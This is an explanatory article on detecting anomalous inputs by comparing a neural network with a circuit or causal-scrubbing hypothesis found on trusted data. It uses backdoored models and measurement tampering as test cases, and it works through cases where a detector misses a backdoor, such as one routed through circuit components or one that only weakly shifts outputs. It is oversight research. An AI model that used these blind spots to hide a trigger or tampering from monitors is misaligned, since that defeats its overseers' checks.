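# Using the gap between a circuit and its model to flag anomalous inputs

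## What does it mean to flag an input because a circuit stops matching the model?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of spotting inputs on which a neural network reaches its output by an unusual internal route, even when neither the input nor the output looks odd. One proposed method uses a circuit, which is a small part of a network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on some set of inputs. The method is to find a circuit on inputs known to be normal, run it alongside the full network on each new input, and flag the input when the two disagree. Researchers have argued for this method more than they have tested it. Most of its parts come from work with a different aim, explaining how language models do small tasks.

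### Circuits, ablation and circuit discovery

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, receives a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this network in a way that suits circuit research well. Each token starts as a vector, which is the first term of a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its result to it, while the stream itself does no processing. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. At the end, a final matrix turns the sum into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

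Because components only add to the residual stream, a late head receives a sum of separate contributions from everything before it, and an experimenter can change one contribution while leaving the others alone. It is therefore natural to draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. At the level of detail used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), its graph has about 32,000 edges.

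*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A simple way to do this is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to that procedure to 26 attention heads. Some respond to a name that has already appeared, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

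$M(x)$ is the full model's output on an input $x$. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph of $M$, and $C(x)$ is the output when the experimenter ablates everything outside $C$. Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it sends on) with a value that carries no information about the current input.

The replacement value can be zero, an average, or an activation from another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's average level as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the fact that a name is there. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input, called the patch input. They chose it because more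 interpretability projects had used it, and they also cite an argument by Chan and colleagues (2022) that zeros and averages both take a network too far from the activations it could really have.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Circuit discovery is the automatic version: a search for a small circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour on a given set of inputs. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it overwrites the edge's activation with the one from the patch input and checks how much worse the match with the full model becomes. The yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are equal. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

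$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C_{\text{without the edge}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) < \tau,$$

where both terms are averages over the dataset and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user picks. A higher $\tau$ generally leaves fewer edges. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges of the 32,000, and earlier manual work had already found every one of them.

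A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the model. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to do the pruning, still measures faithfulness in much the same way, by running the full model and the patched circuit on the same input and computing the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. This gives a separate divergence for each input. Someone who wants to explain a task cares mostly about the average across inputs, but an anomaly detector uses the individual values and flags any input whose divergence is large.

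*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods for finding circuits assume the model handles a whole dataset by one mechanism. They return a single circuit and give no sign if the model uses several mechanisms. This is a nuisance when explaining a task, but in a detector it could cause false alarms, because an ordinary input that the model handles by a rarer mechanism may fit the circuit badly.

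### An output "for the normal reason"

The detection problem comes from Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, who set it out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in 2022. It starts with a function $f$, which is an AI model combined with some property of its output that yields a number, and a dataset $D$ on which $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the "normal reasons" that account for the variation on $D$, and how much from something new.

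Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On every input in the dataset, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Suppose the model is then given a plan in which a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake. The predicted image is the same, so checking it would not reveal the theft. But the usual explanation, that the image stays the same because the diamond stays in place, no longer holds, and a detector that could test this explanation would catch the theft.

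Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the mechanistic version with Christiano, compared the ordinary kind to a factory that throws out any widget several standard deviations off on a couple of measurements. Nobody there needs to know what a bad widget is, only that the average one is good. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same logic to the model's processing, so the two methods can disagree about what is anomalous. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than any in its training. The model still uses the same algorithm, so the mechanistic detector should not flag the input, even though it is new. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives an example of the reverse, in which an image classifier produces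 the ordinary output "airplane" through an unusual process, because someone has put a checkerboard pattern in the picture.

Flagging inputs whose activations are outliers relative to those on normal inputs is a simple but limited way to detect anomalies. Eric Neyman of ARC, in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, gave two reasons to want more. Naive outlier detection treats every direction in activation space as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and the anomaly may not be a linear function of the activations. Keenan and colleagues add that an adversary can craft inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour while keeping the activations looking normal.

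In the practical version of the task, Christiano's dataset is called the trusted set, a collection of inputs on which everyone agrees to treat the model's behaviour as normal. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) lists the other ingredients as the function and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may get to see untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels, because labels would make this an ordinary classification problem.

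There is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by an ARC researcher, no one has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the topic aside. So when a circuit detector flags an input, "anomalous" has only a working meaning, which is that this circuit, under this ablation, stopped matching the model.

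### Why a partial explanation might be enough

In 2024, Erik Jenner argued for using circuits to flag anomalous inputs. Suppose researchers have studied a network only on inputs they are sure are free of tampering. They understand the parts of the network that matter on those inputs. Nobody has worked out what the other parts are for, because they never seemed to do anything important.

Jenner's point is that researchers may be able to detect tampering even when they understand only some parts of the model. On a normal input, those parts account for the output, and the researchers can explain the value of each node from the nodes that feed it. On a tampered input, a part they neglected affects the output, so at least one node takes a value that its known inputs don't explain. The researchers can then tell that a neglected part mattered on this input, but they still don't know what that part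 does.

Jenner then observed that the check never used the researchers' understanding. It used the list of which nodes and edges belong to the explanation, and would work equally well if nobody had ever attached a meaning to any of them. So one can run circuit discovery on the trusted set and skip the slow, human part of interpretability altogether. (Jenner also sketched a version based on causal scrubbing, a stricter way of testing an explanation by resampling activations.)

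The argument works only if the part of the network responsible for the anomaly lies outside the circuit and ablating that part noticeably changes the output. The circuit's faithfulness on the trusted set doesn't guarantee either condition.

A harder problem arises when two things the model might be tracking always agree on the trusted set. Suppose a model predicts whether a human auditor will approve of a company's conduct. On the trusted set the company is honest and the auditor approves, so the model might be tracking either the company's conduct or what the auditor will come to believe. If it tracks the auditor's beliefs, circuit discovery will return the circuit for those beliefs, and that circuit will still match the model when the company fools the auditor. Jenner conceded that the method needs something more in cases like this, where people can't check the answer themselves. He thought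 it could still be useful where people can verify a trusted set broad enough that flagging everything outside it is acceptable.

### Backdoors as the test case

To test such a detector, an experimenter needs inputs that are known to be anomalous. Models that scheme on cue are hard to find, so researchers use backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies language models that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin sequence. The experimenter knows which inputs contain the sequence, and so can mark the detector's answers right or wrong. Christiano recommended backdoors for this reason, and because they are easy to build even in tiny models. He also assumed that a backdoor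 gives the model two qualitatively different mechanisms. That is uncertain, because Lasnier and colleagues found that their triggers work partly through attention heads the model already uses to choose a language.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, a defender must find the trigger, or evidence of one, from the model alone, whereas a detector that checks inputs receives one containing the trigger and only has to recognise it. Christiano expected recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier", and theory gives this some support. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) describes earlier work showing that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal, though averaging the model's output over random perturbations of the input may still expose the backdoor when someone uses it.

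ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats the easier job as a game. The defender sees either a clean function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which. If the attacker has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the two functions disagree rarely enough on ordinary inputs, a defender with unlimited computing power can win, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, one with realistic computing power can't always win.

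The defender's winning strategy in the game looks similar to the circuit detector. The defender trains several models from scratch to imitate the suspect model on ordinary inputs, takes their majority vote, and flags the new input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. A circuit found on the trusted set would similarly stand in for normal behaviour. The proof doesn't carry over to circuits, though, because a circuit is made of pieces of the suspect model rather than trained from scratch.

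This kind of detector gives each input a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, AUROC, is the chance that a random anomalous input scores above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Conmy and colleagues also report areas under ROC curves, but theirs measure how well an algorithm identifies the edges that belong in a circuit, not how well a detector separates anomalous inputs from normal ones.

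Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several language-model backdoors. Their detector makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted set. It uses no circuit, so these results show that the backdoors are detectable, but not whether a circuit would detect them.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a bad false positive rate when anomalies are rare. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous and the detector flags 1% of normal inputs, people will look through about a thousand false alarms for each real case. Xu's answer was a larger trusted set. With a million trusted inputs, a mechanism that appears in none of them should turn up in roughly one new input per million or fewer, so a detector that flagged only unseen mechanisms would seldom be wrong. This holds as long as new inputs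 come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Xu's counterexample was a model whose trusted inputs all date from before 2023. If that model is deployed in 2024, a detector that flags anything absent from the trusted set could flag every input that mentions the date.

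## How is the score computed for a single input?

The circuit detector gives each new input a divergence score, which is the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) computed this score for individual inputs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* to find the ones on which three published circuits match their models worst. A detector can use the same calculation, though they weren't looking for backdoors.

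1. Run a circuit-discovery algorithm on the trusted set and freeze the circuit $C$ that it returns.
2. Run the full model $M$ on the new input $x$ and record its output $M(x)$, the probability it gives to each possible answer.
3. Take a patch input $x'$ from the trusted set and run $C$ on $x$, with every edge outside the circuit carrying its value from $x'$. Call the output $C(x, x')$.
4. Compute the difference between $M(x)$ and $C(x, x')$.
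5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other patch inputs and combine the results into one number.
6. Flag $x$ if that number is above a threshold, which comes from the scores of trusted inputs that the discovery algorithm never used.

### Choosing the circuit

Step 1 already uses the score. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines discovery as a search for the circuit with the lowest average KL divergence from the model, given a limit on how many edges it may keep. The search lowers scores on the inputs it uses, so fresh normal inputs will tend to score higher. ACDC searches by testing edges one at a time. Edge pruning gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its values on $x$ and $x'$, trains all the weights together, and rounds them at the end. Attribution patching is much faster, since it takes only two forward passes and one backward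 pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies it to edges by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of a metric and keeping the edges with the largest results. The metric can't be the KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing is ablated and so has zero gradient there. Researchers instead use a task metric, such as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. The circuit may then match the model on that gap but not on the rest of the output, which would raise a KL score on ordinary inputs.

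The algorithms can give very different circuits. In models with more than 160 million parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. But *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely logit gaps matched across a range of circuit sizes, and EAP-IG did best overall. It therefore makes sense to choose an algorithm that does well on the score the detector will use. Even then, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that when two circuits of equal size came from the same algorithm, the one that was more faithful on average sometimes did worse on held-out inputs.

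### Running the circuit on one input

When the experimenter runs the circuit, some of the contributions that add up to a component's input come from $x$ and others from $x'$. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write this for image models in a form that also fits language models. The input to a component $Y$ is

$$\text{in}_Y = \sum_{X \to Y \text{ in } C} X(x) \; + \sum_{X \to Y \text{ not in } C} X(x'),$$

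where $X(x)$ is what the sender $X$ contributes on $x$. In code, one can start from the ordinary sum. For each edge outside the circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso subtract the sender's contribution on $x$ from the receiver's input and add its contribution on $x'$. Suppose that, along one coordinate, $Y$ receives 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 from three senders, for a total of 3.0. If the third edge is outside the circuit and its sender contributes 0.25 on the patch input, $Y$ receives 3.0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 instead. The third sender can still pass its original −0.5 to some other component, if the circuit includes that edge. Changes also carry forward: once $Y$ has received a different input, it sends a different value along its own edges, including those in the circuit.

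Ablation removes only the information that differs between $x$ and $x'$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" as the patch input. The landmark changes, but both inputs are English sentences about a location, so components that respond to those facts are unaffected. They advise confirming that a circuit is complete by using a wide range of patch inputs that vary everything the circuit is meant to handle.

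If the patch input contains the trigger, the parts of the model outside the circuit will still carry the trigger's signal, and the gap may disappear. Circuit researchers often make a patch input by changing a word or two of the original, which could easily leave the trigger in. Drawing patch inputs from the trusted set avoids this, but it can also widen the gap on harmless inputs. On the greater-than task, where the model must continue a date range with a later year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used only harmless inputs and measured an average KL of 0.08 nats when the patch input shared the original's event and century, and 2.09 when they mixed inputs freely.

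### Comparing the two outputs

The obvious choice for step 4 is the KL divergence, which compares the two outputs across every possible answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,x')\big) = \sum_i M_i(x)\,\ln\frac{M_i(x)}{C_i(x,x')}.$$

Here $M_i(x)$ is the model's probability for answer $i$, and the score is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the simplest and most robust metric to optimise in circuit discovery. It also suits detection because it doesn't require specifying the right answer or guessing which answer an attacker wants.

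Take an invented model with three possible answers. On a clean input, $M$ gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and $C$ gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The score is

$$0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.80} + 0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.15} + 0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.05} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}.$$

Now someone adds a trigger that makes the model choose the third answer, so $M$ gives 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. If the backdoor works entirely through parts outside the circuit, $C$ gives the same probabilities as before, and the score is

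$$0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.80} + 0.03\ln\tfrac{0.03}{0.15} + 0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.7 \text{ nats}.$$

The third answer accounts for the high score, since the model gives it 19 times the probability that the circuit does.

If the trigger instead works through components in the circuit, $C$ also gives the attacker's answer. If its probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93, for example, the score falls to 0.005 nats. This is below the clean input's score of 0.04, so any threshold low enough to flag the triggered input would also flag the clean one.

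KL can also miss a weak backdoor. Suppose the trigger only raises the probability of the third answer from 2% to 10%, so that $M$ gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.07 and 0.10 while $C$ stays at its clean values. The score is about 0.05 nats, barely more than for the clean input, even though a model that samples its answers would give the attacker's answer 10% of the time.

A high KL doesn't always mean that the circuit and the model give different answers. In the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the greater-than circuit, the KL was above 5 nats, but the circuit's top answer always matched the model's. These inputs had late years such as 1694, which leave few valid continuations, while the patch inputs had years ending in 01, which allow nearly any continuation. The circuit probably spread its probability too widely.

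In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) sometimes got infinite KL values because rounding had turned very small probabilities into exact zeros. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits should prevent this. Another practical problem is choosing where in the text to compute the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* computes KL only at the final position, which is enough for a one-word answer. If a trigger changes something halfway through a long reply, the detector needs a score at each position.

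### Other scores, and the trouble with loss

A logit gap is the difference between the logits of two chosen answers, $a$ and $b$. Writing $G_M(x)$ for the model's gap and $G_C(x,x')$ for the circuit's, the score is

$$\big|G_C(x,x') - G_M(x)\big|.$$

The absolute value matters because the circuit's gap can be larger or smaller than the model's. While Conmy and colleagues were pruning a model on the task of choosing the right name, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit Wang and colleagues found. A circuit's gap can be larger than the model's if the circuit leaves out negative components, which push against the model's output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit gap over plain probability partly because measuring probability can miss such components.

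Their aim was to locate components for a known task, where the experimenter knows which two answers to compare, but a defender doesn't know which answer the attacker will choose. Suppose the logit-gap score compares the first two answers in the example, and the trigger makes $M$ assign the three answers probabilities of 0.08, 0.015 and 0.905. Most of the probability is now on the third answer, but the ratio between the first two is the same as the circuit's. The logit-gap score is therefore zero, while the KL divergence is 2.4 nats.

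Circuit papers often compare a circuit with its model by dividing the change in the circuit's gap between $x'$ and $x$ by the change in the model's gap. This ratio is risky for single inputs. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects, searching for a separate circuit for each sentence. One sentence's ratio was still off by as much as 20, while most sentences from the same template did well. They attributed such errors to a near-zero denominator, because the model's gap had hardly changed, rather than to a badly wrong circuit. The plain difference avoids that problem, but in their data it tended to grow with the size of the model's own effect, so inputs on which the model has a strong preference may score higher without being anomalous.

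A cruder score is 1 if $M$ and $C$ have different top answers and 0 if they agree. It would catch the full backdoor in the example, but not the one that reaches only 10%. It can also raise a false alarm when two answers are nearly tied and a tiny change swaps them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that logit differences reflect what a patch has done better than this kind of yes-or-no measure does.

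The last candidate is the difference in loss. For an input whose correct answer is $y$, the model's loss is $-\ln M_y(x)$, and the score is the circuit's loss minus the model's:

$$-\ln C_y(x,x') + \ln M_y(x).$$

Computing the difference in loss requires the correct answer, which an untrusted input doesn't come with. Even with the answer, the circuit's loss minus the model's can be negative on an anomalous input, because a backdoor makes the full model wrong and a circuit without the backdoor may still be right. In the example, if the first answer is correct, the model's loss on the triggered input is 3.91 nats and the circuit's is only 0.22. The difference is −3.69, compared with +0.12 on the clean input. Ablation usually makes a model worse, so a detector might flag only large positive differences, but it would then treat the triggered input as the more normal of the two. Taking the absolute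 value would fix the sign problem, but the detector would still need the correct answer. The sign needs the same attention when the second loss comes from causal scrubbing.

The model's own output can stand in for the label. If $y$ is the model's top answer, the score is 0.12 on the clean input and 2.94 on the triggered one, both with the right sign. One can also use every answer as a label in turn, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The weighted difference in loss is then

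$$\sum_i M_i(x)\big[-\ln C_i(x,x') + \ln M_i(x)\big],$$

which is the KL divergence again. So without labels, the loss score either becomes KL or keeps only the part of it that concerns the top answer.

The table gives each score for the worked example. The logit gap compares the first two answers.

| Score | Clean input | Triggered, backdoor outside the circuit | Triggered, backdoor inside the circuit |
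|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.04 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| Difference in logit gap | 0.75 | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| Top answers differ | no | yes | no |
| Loss on the correct answer, circuit minus model | 0.12 | −3.69 | 0.00 |
| Loss on the model's top answer, circuit minus model | 0.12 | 2.94 | 0.02 |

Changing the score doesn't rescue the detector in the last column.

### Combining patch inputs

The circuit's output depends on the patch input as well as on $x$, so a score from one patch input may mostly reflect that choice. With $k$ patch inputs, the two simplest ways to combine the results are

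$$S_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,x'_j)\big), \qquad S_{\max}(x) = \max_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,x'_j)\big).$$

A single bad patch input can distort the maximum. One circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested comes from a small model that fills in parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. They paired 1,000 inputs with 1,000 patch inputs and ran the circuit on all million pairs. The same patch input appeared in seven of the ten worst pairs. Its function had parameters called "file" and "filename", and in all seven pairs the circuit's top answer was "file", a word that wasn't in the original input. A detector that used this patch input and took the maximum would give high scores to many harmless inputs.

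Taking the maximum score across patch inputs can fail where the mean works, and vice versa. Suppose a clean input scores 0.04 with nine patch inputs and 12 with the tenth, while a triggered input scores 2.7 with all ten. The maximum ranks the clean input as more anomalous, 12 to 2.7. The mean ranks them correctly, at about 1.2 for the clean input and 2.7 for the triggered one. But if the backdoor shows up with only one patch input, and the triggered input scores 0.04 with the other nine, its mean is about 0.3 and the maximum would be the better choice.

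A third option is to average the circuit's probabilities over the patch inputs and compute a single KL at the end. The result is never higher than the mean of the separate scores. Averaging also limits how much one bad patch input can raise the score. With ten patch inputs, one can add at most $\ln(10/9)$, or about 0.1 nats, to the score the other nine would give. The drawback is that one patch input can also lower the score a lot. If the circuit gives the attacker's answer with just one of the ten, the worked example's score drops from 2.7 to 1.7 nats, while the mean of the separate scores drops only to 2.4.

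The number of patch inputs needed depends on the summary. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result for sample percentiles, which implies that the largest score from 59 independently drawn patch inputs has a 95% chance of reaching the true 95th percentile for that input. Adding patch inputs can raise the maximum but never lower it, so trusted and new inputs need the same number of patch inputs for their scores to be comparable.

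Each extra patch input adds computing time. The detector runs the full model on $x$ once and the circuit once per patch input. It also needs the model's activations on every patch input, but it can compute and store those in advance. Scoring an input with $k$ patch inputs takes $1 + k$ forward passes, or $1 + 2k$ without the stored activations. With 59 patch inputs and stored activations, that is 60 passes, compared with one in ordinary use.

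Using a small circuit doesn't reduce the computation in these passes, because the experimenter feeds different values into the network without shrinking it. Conmy and colleagues note that their techniques generally slow forward passes down. Components also no longer share one running sum, since each may receive a different mix of values from $x$ and $x'$. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep every earlier component's output in a list and build each component's input from it. This takes more memory than ordinary pruning, but they could still train on a model with 13 billion parameters by spreading the work over several GPUs.

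## How does a causal-scrubbing hypothesis yield a score for one input?

Jenner's other version of the detector replaces the circuit with a causal-scrubbing hypothesis. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced the method to replace researchers' ad hoc checks on their explanations of neural networks. Any explanation of a network implies that many of its activations could be swapped for activations from other inputs without hurting performance. Scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can, all at once, and measures how much worse the network performs. A circuit test swaps only activations outside the circuit, but scrubbing also swaps those inside it whenever two inputs should be equivalent for a component.

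### Turning an explanation into swaps

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. The graph $G$ is the network plus the calculation of the loss, so its input includes the correct answer and its output is a single number. Researchers may redraw $G$ in any way that preserves its output on every input, for example by splitting one head's output into two parts. The graph $I$ is the interpretation, and its nodes compute things a person can understand. The map $c$ pairs each node of $I$ with a node of $G$. Components of $G$ that are not paired with a node of $I$ count as unimportant.

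Redwood Research illustrates this with an input of three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether $z_1$ is above 3, B checks whether $z_2$ is above 3, and D works out whether at least one of them is. The test is whether A's activation on one input can replace its activation on another when $z_1$ is above 3 in both, as in (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). This doesn't require knowing how A represents its answer, because the map doesn't translate activations into meanings. A component C also feeds into D but has no counterpart in $I$, so its activation can come from any input.

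The same input reaches the output by many routes, and a component may matter on one route and not on another. Scrubbing therefore treats the graph as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. Swapping an activation on one branch then means changing the copies that feed that branch. The full tree can be enormous. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 choices in each of 12 layers, or about $10^{17}$ paths, even before counting token positions. The algorithm never builds this tree. It works backwards from the output, one branch at a time:

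1. Take an input $x$ and start at the output of $G$.
2. For each important component that feeds the current node, draw a random input from the dataset that agrees with the current one on the value of that component's partner in $I$. Move to that component, treat the new draw as the current input, and repeat.
3. For the unimportant components that feed the node, draw one random input with no conditions and use their activations on it.
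4. When a branch reaches the network's input, use the current draw, and compute forward to the output.

A branch stops at the first unimportant component, because one ordinary forward pass supplies that activation. Even so, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Unimportant components that feed the same node use the same randomly drawn input, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher represented a layer as one node or as twelve heads. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the procedure makes the tree's inputs as random as possible while each node of $I$ still receives its usual distribution of values.

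Suppose the three numbers run from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the model always puts 90% on the right answer, yes or no. Its loss is then $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ on every input. To scrub (1, 6, 2), whose answer is yes, the experimenter first draws another input with the answer yes for D, say (5, 0, 3). To match it, the experimenter draws an input whose first number is above 3 for A, such as (7, 2, 2), and one whose second number is not above 3 for B, such as (4, 1, 6). Any input can be used for C. D combines the activations from these inputs and still puts 90% on yes, so the loss stays at 0.105.

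A worse hypothesis leaves out B, so that only $z_1$ is supposed to matter. When $z_1$ is above 3, the answer is yes whatever B's activation is. When it isn't, B's activation comes from a random input and the model is right only half the time. The average loss over the dataset rises from 0.105 to 0.65.

### Loss recovered

To put such results on a common scale, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the percentage of loss recovered:

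$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{rand}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{rand}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{rand}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. In the example, $L_{\text{rand}}$ is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.56 a model would get by always giving yes a 75% probability, because the model is often confidently wrong about the shuffled answers. The correct hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss and the one without B recovers 33%. This percentage can go above 100 or below zero, and the appendix treats it as an aid for comparing losses that has little meaning as a fraction.

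Real explanations have scored lower than researchers hoped. Redwood Research scrubbed a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. Tests of parts of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, but a test of the whole explanation, which combined activations from up to 51 inputs, recovered 72%. For induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, the simple textbook account recovered 35%, and adding more pathways raised that to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote a few months later that he didn't really know what such numbers meant. He suggested using scrubbing to find explanations and then judging them by whether they help with a further task, such as telling apart two mechanisms in a model. Flagging anomalous inputs would be another task of this kind.

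### From a hypothesis to a detector

Jenner proposes searching for a circuit that recovers a good share of the loss on the trusted set, then flagging any new input whose scrubbed loss is much worse than that of the trusted inputs. He acknowledged that deciding which circuits to search over and searching them efficiently are both hard.

As with a circuit, the loss must use the model's own answer as its label to catch a backdoor that makes the model wrong. Suppose C contains a backdoor that reverses the model's answer when the third number is 7, and no trusted input has a 7 there. The hypothesis that leaves out C still recovers 100% on the trusted set. On (5, 1, 7), the right answer is yes, but the model puts 90% on no. Scrubbing replaces C's activation with one from a trusted input, so the scrubbed model puts 90% on yes. Its loss is 2.30 when measured against the model's answer, so the recipe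 catches the backdoor. If the label were the right answer, the loss would be 0.105, the same as on any trusted input, and the recipe would miss it.

This problem doesn't come up in measurement tampering, Jenner's main case. The "correct" answer there is what a sensor reports, and the model successfully predicts the tampered report. Its loss is low and the scrubbed loss is high, so the recipe works as intended.

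In the example, (5, 1, 7) itself never enters the scrubbed network. The interpretation assigns it the answer yes, and every activation then comes from trusted inputs that fit. This only works if someone can compute the interpretation on the new input and the trusted set contains a match. Redwood Research warns that a match may not exist, for instance when a hypothesis concerns particular names at several exact positions in a text. In the original method an input can always match itself, so when there is no other match the algorithm leaves the activation unchanged. A detector that did this with an untrusted input would miss any anomaly on that branch. It could instead flag every input without a match, but it would then often flag inputs merely for being new.

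In 2024, Oliver Daniels described scrubbing in the language of ARC's heuristic estimation, which estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent except for connections specified in an "argument". Daniels distinguished structural ablations, which swap in random inputs on chosen paths, from semantic ablations, in which the replacement must match the original in some respect. A structural hypothesis only lists which paths matter and needs no interpretation, so it suits a detector that works without human understanding.

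In this account, a structural argument sorts the tree's copies of the input into blocks. One block keeps the real input, and each of the others gets a random trusted input shared by all the paths in that block. If every path keeps the real input, the output is the same as the full model's, and if every path gets its own random input, the output doesn't depend on the real input at all. Suppose there are four paths and 1,000 trusted inputs, and two of the paths keep the real input. If the other two get separate random inputs, there are a million possible combinations, but if they share one, there are only a thousand.

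Some penalty on keeping paths is essential. Without one, the search could keep them all, which would recover 100% of the loss and leave a detector with nothing to compare. Daniels considered several penalties. One measures how much randomness the argument removes: with $T$ paths, $b$ blocks that receive random inputs, and a trusted set of size $|D|$, it is

$$(T-b)\ln|D|.$$

For the four paths above, it comes to 13.8 nats with separate draws and 20.7 nats with a shared draw. Daniels was unsure whether this was the right measure.

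Once the search has found a partition, the detector can score a new input without any further design. It feeds the new input to the paths that the partition reserves for the real input, feeds the other paths inputs sampled from the trusted set, and averages the loss over many samples. Some other heuristic estimators propagate averages and correlations through the network to predict its average output, and need a separate rule to score individual inputs.

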